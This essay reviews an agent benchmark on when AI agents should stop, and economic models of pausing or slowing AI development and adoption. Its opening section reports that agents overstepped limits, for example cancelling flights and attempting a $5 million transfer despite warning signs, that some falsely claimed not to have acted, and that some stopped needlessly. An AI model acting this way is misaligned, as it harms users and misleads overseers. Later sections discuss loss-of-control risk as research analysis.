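An agent that refuses everything never destroys any data, so a good test has to count needless stops as well as missed dangers. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in the first task of each pair, and the second is the same except for one change that gives it a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, two conflicting records or a failed tool. To pass, the agent has to act in the first task and refuse or ask for clarification in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

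None of the 17 models tested passed more than 59.5 percent of the pairs, and the average was 45.7 percent. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6 percent of the tasks where they should act and stopped correctly in 59.1 percent of those where they should stop. They therefore failed to stop in about two in five of the tasks where they should have. They stopped needlessly in at most one in five of the tasks where they should act, since some of the failures to act were probably ordinary mistakes. For high-stakes actions, the average pass rate was about 36 percent.

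The models were no more likely to stop correctly in tasks that involved changes, such as sending an email or deleting a file, than in tasks that asked only for information. The rates were 58.5 percent and 61.8 percent, respectively. Not all of the changes were irreversible, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that an action's permanence doesn't by itself make the models more likely to stop.

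Not noticing the problem explains only some of these failures. When the reason for stopping appeared during the task, 74 percent of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's output. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to make a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money. In 2.6 percent of the tasks where it should have stopped, the agent acted and then said it had not, or would not. Such a false statement can keep the user from looking for damage while there is still time to repair it.

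Models with similar overall scores can make opposite kinds of error, and which kind is worse depends on the stakes. Suppose an agent judges by itself whether to delete the archive, with the success rates Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured, and leaves the files alone whenever it stops. The table shows the agent's expected value for three sizes of harm.

| | Harm of 10 | Harm of 30 | Harm of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
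| Always deletes | 6.0 | 2.0 | −52.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (acts 91.7%, stops 43.6%) | 6.2 | 4.0 | −26.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (acts 76.5%, stops 79.0%) | 5.7 | 4.9 | −6.5 |
| Waits a day for the owner | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The bolder model does better than the more careful one until the harm exceeds about 17. When the harm is 300, both do worse than an agent that never deletes anything. Waiting for a reliable owner is best in every column, so even the more careful model should ask if it can, rather than rely on its own judgement.

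The models date from May 2026 or earlier, and later ones may do better, but past progress was uneven. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than older ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families had become better at acting and worse at stopping. Across models, skill at completing tasks did not predict knowing when to stop, so we can't expect general improvement to solve the problem.

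Asking the user can also introduce a mistake. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) presents a test in which an agent completes a job correctly, then receives a false complaint about it. An agent that accepts the complaint may destroy good work to fix a problem that doesn't exist. A user's objection is a good reason to pause and check the work, but it may not justify another irreversible action.

### Can an agent's uncertainty set the threshold?

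To apply the rule for waiting, an agent has to estimate its chance of being wrong, and for serious harms even a very small chance is enough to justify asking. If a mistake is 10,000 times as bad as asking, the agent should act without asking only when its chance of being wrong is below about 0.01 percent. A score that ranks a mistaken step above a correct one 71 percent of the time can help choose which steps to check, but it doesn't show whether the chance of error is 0.01 percent or 1 percent. Such a low error rate is also hard to verify. An agent that made no mistakes in 3,000 trials could still have a true error rate of 0.1 percent, ten times the limit in this example.

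Asking a model how confident it is doesn't solve this. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run, when an agent may have more unfinished work to damage.

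Even if an agent's confidence were accurate at each step, a developer couldn't work out the risk of a long task by multiplying each step's chance of success, because errors in real runs are linked, as Lin and colleagues found. Suppose each of 50 steps has a 1 percent chance of a mistake. The agent gets through the whole task without one about 61 percent of the time if mistakes are independent, 99 percent if they always occur together, and 50 percent if no two ever occur in the same run.

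Rough figures are enough, however, when asking takes little effort and the possible loss is large, as in the archive example. The agent can then decide to ask based only on a label that marks the action as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi applied their labels to 2,158 recorded runs. Their guard would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. A simpler rule that separated reading from writing caught 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard added nine requests for approval, about one per 134 runs. The attacks came from people trying to misuse the agent, so the result doesn't show how well the guard would catch an agent's own mistakes.

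*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) estimates that 90 percent of destructive tools available through the Model Context Protocol run without any confirmation on the server's side, with a margin of error from 82 to 95 percent. The program that runs the agent can still ask the user for confirmation, but users can often turn this off. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who did so because routine confirmations kept interrupting their work. Two of their agents later deleted temporary tables from production systems. The developers had meant to rebuild these tables, so nobody lost anything, but nothing in the setup would have stopped the agents from deleting important ones.

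## Does the argument support pausing AI development?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities at almost every task, until scientists broadly agree that companies can do it safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes both appeals. Each asks an uncertain agent, here a company or a whole society, to wait before taking a step it may be unable to undo.

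The archive agent could easily wait because it knew that an answer would come the next day, that nobody else was about to delete the archive, and that it could still act afterwards. A society that pauses AI development can't be sure that an answer will come soon, that nobody else will go ahead, or that it can still act later. People may also die because of the delay.

### Slow adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. After a disaster, the new technology does at least as much harm as good in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors can't switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it thinks one is.

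A sector should switch to the new technology once

extra output per year > μ × λ × η × *K*.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would strike if it is, η is the chance that the sector would then be stuck with the technology, and *K* is the total loss from being stuck, with later losses discounted. This is close to Bernanke's rule for when to commit to an investment.

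For example, suppose the new technology starts out 20 percent more productive than the old one, which improves by 1 percent a year. Society discounts the future at 5 percent a year and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the new technology is harmful. If it is, a disaster strikes at a rate of 10 percent a year, and each sector using the technology has a 50 percent chance of being stuck. The table shows how many years a sector should wait if no disaster happens in the meantime.

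| Harm after a disaster, as a multiple of the sector's output | New technology improves 3% a year | New technology improves 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 16.4 |

The least dangerous sectors should switch first, and the others should follow as society becomes more confident. Every sector in the example should also wait longer to adopt the technology that improves faster. Acemoglu and Lensman explain that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and that fast growth puts most of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses only a small share of them.

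Unregulated firms may adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. A government could correct this with a different tax for each sector. If that is impractical, it may help to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a disaster seems unlikely enough.

This argument supports slow adoption, not a pause in development. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so a sector that waits can later adopt a better version. If laboratories stopped work, there would be no better version to adopt. Society also learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption mostly for simplicity, though they consider it reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widely used.

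### Learning from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) makes the opposite assumption, that society learns about AI's harms only by using AI. The model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* per period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage *d*. AI is harmful with probability μ. If it is, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of possible uses in which society has adopted AI.

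If society can abandon AI after bad news, adopting it everywhere at once is worth

*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*,

where δ (delta) is the weight of the second period relative to the first. This is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*). (Gans's own statement of the threshold has a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoffs imply a plus.) With a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and δ at 0.9, the threshold is 39 percent. Without any prospect of learning, it would be only 25 percent.

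If adoption is irreversible, a society that adopts AI in a share *x* of its uses can later expand but can't retreat. When partial adoption is best, the best share is

*x* = ½ + (*b* − μ*d*) / (2δμ(*d* − *b*)).

The table uses the same numbers to compare the best first-period policies.

| Probability that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning, reversible adoption | Learning, irreversible adoption |
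|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Adopt everywhere | Adopt everywhere | Adopt everywhere |
| 20% | Adopt everywhere | Adopt everywhere | Adopt in 69% of uses |
| 28% | Don't adopt | Adopt everywhere | Adopt in 42% of uses |
| 35% | Don't adopt | Adopt everywhere | Don't adopt |
| 45% | Don't adopt | Don't adopt | Don't adopt |

At a probability of 28 percent, AI is a bad bet on average, but using it for one period is a worthwhile experiment. Society should run the experiment at full scale if it can reverse its choice, but a smaller experiment is better if it can't, because it must then keep whatever it adopts now.

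The two models therefore suit different harms. Gans mainly considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can notice and respond to while AI is in use. Losing control of a superintelligence would be more like Costello's match, because the event that settled the question would also be the disaster. A pause has quasi-option value for that danger only if people can learn about the danger in some other way, such as by testing weaker systems or running a stronger one in confinement.

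### The cost of delay

Even if people can learn safely, waiting may lose lives that a superintelligence could save, as Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared human goals might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore compares launching one to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

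His simplest model has two choices: launch now or never launch. People alive today can expect to live another 40 years on average. He assumes that after a successful launch they would face the same death rate as healthy 20-year-olds do now, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* is below about 97 percent.

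This comparison ignores the option to launch later, which is the mistake behind the traditional net-present-value rule. Bostrom's next model adds that option. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, which are 1/40 and 1/1,400 in this case. Let *p*₀ be the risk of catastrophe from launching today, and suppose that safety research cuts the risk by a fraction *g* each year. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the best time to launch is

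*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or at once if the formula gives a negative number.

Suppose that the risk is 50 percent today and falls by 10 percent a year. Then *r* is 0.105 and the best time to launch is 9.49 × ln 2.68, or about 9.4 years from now. By then, the risk will have fallen to 19 percent, but about 21 percent of the people alive today will have died. The average remaining life expectancy of everyone alive today is 910 years under this plan, compared with 700 with an immediate launch and 40 with no launch.

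The number of years of life that a successful launch would give people has little effect on the best time to launch. If it were 14,000 instead of 1,400, the best time would be only three months earlier. This is because someone who dies before the launch loses all of those years, as does someone who dies in a failed launch. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile, roughly, if that year's research lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than people's chance of dying in that year and missing a successful launch.

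The formula gives the following waits in years.

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 2% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | Launch now | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 19.7 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Risk at launch, after any wait | 54% | 19% | 3% | 1% |

A long wait is best only when the risk starts high and falls fairly slowly. If the risk falls quickly, a short wait is enough because researchers soon finish most of the work. If it hardly falls at all, waiting usually achieves too little to justify the delay.

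Other assumptions change the best waiting time moderately. In the 50 percent case, discounting future years of life by 3 percent a year lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life before it, the wait would shorten to 6.7 years. The best wait also depends on how long a person has left to live. Someone with ten years left should want a launch in about four months, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because they tend to have less to lose and less time to wait.

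### What the person-affecting stance leaves out

All of these figures count only people alive today, an approach Bostrom calls a person-affecting stance. Extinction is bad in this model because about eight billion people would die, and the loss of later generations adds nothing to the harm. Bostrom leaves a calculation that includes future people for later work.

Including them would change the result greatly. If the aim is for humanity to survive, the danger of waiting is that humanity dies out from some other cause, not that an individual dies of old age. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) uses an illustrative background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year and a deployment risk that falls by 10 percent a year. If we put these numbers into Bostrom's formula and assume no further extinction risk after a successful launch, a society that faces a 50 percent deployment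 risk today should wait about 38 years, until that risk is below 1 percent. Binder concludes that people who care mainly about their own survival will accept more risk than is best for humanity.

Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI and disagree by decades about when to launch it.

### Tests that can change the plan

In Bostrom's timing model, waiting makes the system safer, but nobody learns anything that could change the launch date. The value of waiting is therefore simple option value, with no quasi-option value. He adds learning in a later version, where developers are unsure how dangerous their system is and test it repeatedly. At the start, they consider seven levels of risk between 1 and 99 percent equally likely. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing the test equals its current risk.

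The best plan then makes the launch date depend on test results instead of fixing it in advance. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and continue safety work if it keeps failing. Testing raised the expected value in Bostrom's calculations, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch.

The tests are useful only because developers can respond to a failure by doing more work. Suppose they could only launch now or abandon the project forever, and a series of failures had convinced them that the risk was 90 percent. Launching would still be worth 0.1 × 1,400 = 140 expected years of life, compared with 40 for abandoning the project. Even this result would not change their decision, so the tests would be worthless to them. Tests are also worthless to a developer that will launch whatever they show.

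### When should a pause come?

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first system capable of superhuman work exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. He assumes a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then diminishing returns. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Under many settings of his model, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once the system exists, and it can even be best to speed up beforehand to reach the productive period sooner.

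Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a condition under which this is right. Gan's scenario starts when AI can do all software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. Without a pause, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan takes these figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and notes that others put the danger much lower. In surveys of AI researchers, for instance, the median estimates are between 5 and 10 percent.

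This scenario involves two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from running a system of a given ability, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from moving to a more capable system, and it depends on how far the laboratory advances, not how long it takes. Slowing down therefore increases the state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged, unless people use the time to make later systems safer.

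The value of pausing for a month is approximately

*mA* − *w*.

A month's pause is worth *mA* − *w*, where *A* is the total hazard still to come, *m* is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the hazard of running the current system for that month. A total hazard of *H* corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−*H*), so a probability of 75 percent corresponds to a hazard of 1.386. At the start of the scenario, a month's pause is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. After about month 16, the value is negative, because the current system is already dangerous and little development remains for safety research to make safer.

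This formula favours an early pause. If the laboratory pauses capability research for the first 12 months and uses the computing power for safety research instead, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent. A later pause can be better if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, or if lessons from early systems stop applying to later ones. The table shows Gan's results for a 12-month pause.

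| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early lessons that still apply at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A much later pause is best only when both conditions hold, and even then the better timing lowers the risk by only 3 percentage points, compared with at least 44 for pausing at all. If these figures are roughly right, a society that is unsure when to pause loses little by pausing early, provided it can pause only once and uses the pause for safety research.

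The least certain number in the model is the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Suppose a regulator wants to cap the danger at about 1.6 percent per company per month and delay progress by no more than a year. Without safety research, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes and gets all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, and all of them together take 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months (the original 18 plus the year of delay), so it can meet both goals only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as Gan assumes.

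Gan also describes a policy that is certain to keep both promises if the productivity figure is at least 69 percent. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone and then repeats its original development path. Because it now has four times as much computing power, it needs only an eighth of it for capability research. At 69 percent, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

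If safety research achieved nothing, a long slowdown would increase the risk of catastrophe because dangerous systems would operate for longer. For example, a rule limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, because the laboratory would resume with more chips and pass through the dangerous stages faster. But this result assumes that rapid progress is no more dangerous, per step, than slow progress. Bostrom lists the same build-up of unused computing power as one way a pause could backfire.

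### When a rival may not wait

Gan's 12-month limit represents the time a rival would need to catch up. Competition can also remove the reason to wait. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do every kind of intellectual work that people do. Suppose the first to deploy it takes the whole prize, worth *V*, after paying a cost *I*. The system is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, both countries suffer a catastrophe of size *D*.

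A country that deploys first expects

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and a country whose rival deploys first expects

−(1 − π)*D*.

The catastrophe appears in both expressions, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Deploying first is better whenever π*V* is more than *I*, however large *D* is. In the bad-news principle, the benefit cancelled out instead.

Suppose that the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs each country 200, and the system is safe with probability 0.6. Deploying first is worth 60 − 80 − 10 = −30, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −80. Each country therefore rushes to deploy a system that it would rather nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the suicide region, which here runs from about 17 to 150. If the catastrophe cost 2,000 instead of 200, the range would extend to 1,350, because it would take a larger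 prize to justify the risk.

Beliefs about safety can make the race worse. If a country thinks its own system has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent, it sees an additional benefit of 0.1 × *D* in going first. A larger catastrophe gives it a stronger reason to hurry. Both countries may reason this way, although they can't both have the safer system.

Tan's result depends on a rival that is certain to deploy if the other country waits. Let *q* be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys and both countries get 0. Waiting is then worth −*q*(1 − π)*D*, so deploying first is better only if

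π*V* − *I* > (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*.

With a catastrophe of 200, a country should wait unless it thinks the rival is more than 37.5 percent likely to deploy. That threshold rises to about 94 percent with a catastrophe of 2,000. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters if there is a realistic chance the rival will hold back. It would also matter if the rival needed more time and used it to build a safer system.

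Tan proposes two ways to weaken the incentive to race. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system legally liable for the damage, while the follower would owe nothing. Liability would have to work as a deterrent, since nobody could collect damages after an existential disaster. The other is to guarantee the follower a share of the benefits. In the example, neither country would have a reason to go first if that share were at least 42 percent.

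### Could self-interest lead to a moratorium?

Roussel and colleagues argue that countries might pause without giving up their own interests. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, in which case both states lose *C*.

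Roussel and colleagues give formulas for the values of *C* at which each state should pause. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the levels they consider. If *C* is 4, meaning that losing control is four times as bad as a safe win is good, each state's expected payoff is as follows.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
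|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| Race | 0.20 | −0.18 |

A state does better to pause if its rival pauses, because racing adds a danger that outweighs the improved chance of winning, but it does better to race if its rival races. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one where both states pause and one where both race, and which one happens depends on whether they trust each other. With these settings, racing is best whatever the rival does if *C* is below about 1.6, and pausing is best whatever the rival does if *C* is above about 8.9. Between those values, a treaty that lets each side check on the other could move them from racing to pausing without changing what either side wants.

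Pausing is easier when the gap between winning and losing is smaller. If the loser still gets half as much as the winner, the two thresholds fall to about 0.3 and 3.9. A state far behind may be harder to persuade, because racing could be its only chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that people now consider loss of control worse than they used to. These are indirect evidence of what a government would do if it thought it was about to win.

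The disagreement with Tan comes largely from different assumptions about what a cautious country can achieve. In Tan's model, waiting can't prevent the catastrophe. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states that pause avoid it completely, and each still has an even chance of eventually winning with a safe system. Their "pause" is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to a permanent halt. A moratorium would be harder to sustain if careful development still carried some risk or if a state could cheat undetected.

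### Could people restart after a pause?

A pause preserves the option to build advanced AI only if people can end the pause. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, a quickly written list from November 2026, the researcher Katja Grace argues that the risk of never restarting is low because people are unlikely to forget a technology with such large benefits. Grace compares people who hold the opposite view to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. Grace suggests that this view assumes people today are much more capable of acting than people in the future will be. Grace also considers the harm from too much regulation minuscule compared with the harm from too little.

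Bostrom takes the danger more seriously and describes how a short moratorium could become permanent in practice. People often care much more about immediate risks than distant ones, so whenever the launch date arrives they may postpone it again. This could happen even if everyone's preferences stay consistent over time. Leaders will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so each generation of them may prefer to wait a few decades, and the next may then make the same choice. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, but he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body that controls the timing.

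The earlier example shows how much this matters. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, waiting 9.4 years is worth 910 years of life, launching now is worth 700 and never launching is worth 40. If *z* is the probability that the pause never ends, pausing is worth

(1 − *z*) × 910 + *z* × 40.

This is more than 700 as long as *z* is below about 24 percent. If the risk today were 80 percent, a pause would be worth accepting with up to a 69 percent chance that it would be permanent. But if the risk were 20 percent, the best pause would last only eight months and gain so little that a 0.1 percent chance of permanence would rule it out. Supporting a pause therefore requires Grace's confidence about restarting if one thinks the danger is moderate, but not if one thinks it is very high.

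These figures again count only people alive today, for whom a century-long pause is permanent. For humanity as a whole, later generations can end a pause that has gone on too long, but nobody can reverse extinction. This difference favours Grace's side if future people count, unless enforcing the pause also takes away people's ability to end it. Bostrom mentions that danger, since a worldwide ban would need strong controls and might lead towards totalitarian government.

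The form of the pause affects how easily it can end. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use some of its lead for extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but it may push work into military programmes or less careful countries. A strict international ban would prevent some of this but would be the most likely to become permanent. A rule could instead allow development to resume once a system meets set safety standards. Bostrom thinks such a rule might in theory be better than a ban, but that officials may struggle to define the standards precisely enough.

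### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a small pause of the first kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

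The delay will have little direct effect on the pace of AI. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The 14-day rule is also mild compared with one of the group's own proposals, described by Gan, in which laboratories would do their AI research with models at least nine months old.

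If a pause slows progress only slightly, it also delays the benefits only slightly. By Bostrom's measure, a pause that delays the benefits of superintelligence by three days is worthwhile for people alive today if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 5,000. Six weeks of work on security and alignment might plausibly reduce the risk by that much, though nobody has measured whether it will. Most of the reduction in risk would have to come from this work, because two or three extra days give the rest of the world almost no time to learn anything.

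There is little danger that training will never restart, since Anthropic has named a month for it to begin. Competition is a more serious limit on pausing. Bostrom wrote earlier in 2026 that any developer's lead was only a few months, so a company could repeat such delays only a few times before others overtook it. If it ended a pause to keep up, its rivals' progress would determine how long the pause lasted, regardless of its own safety test results.
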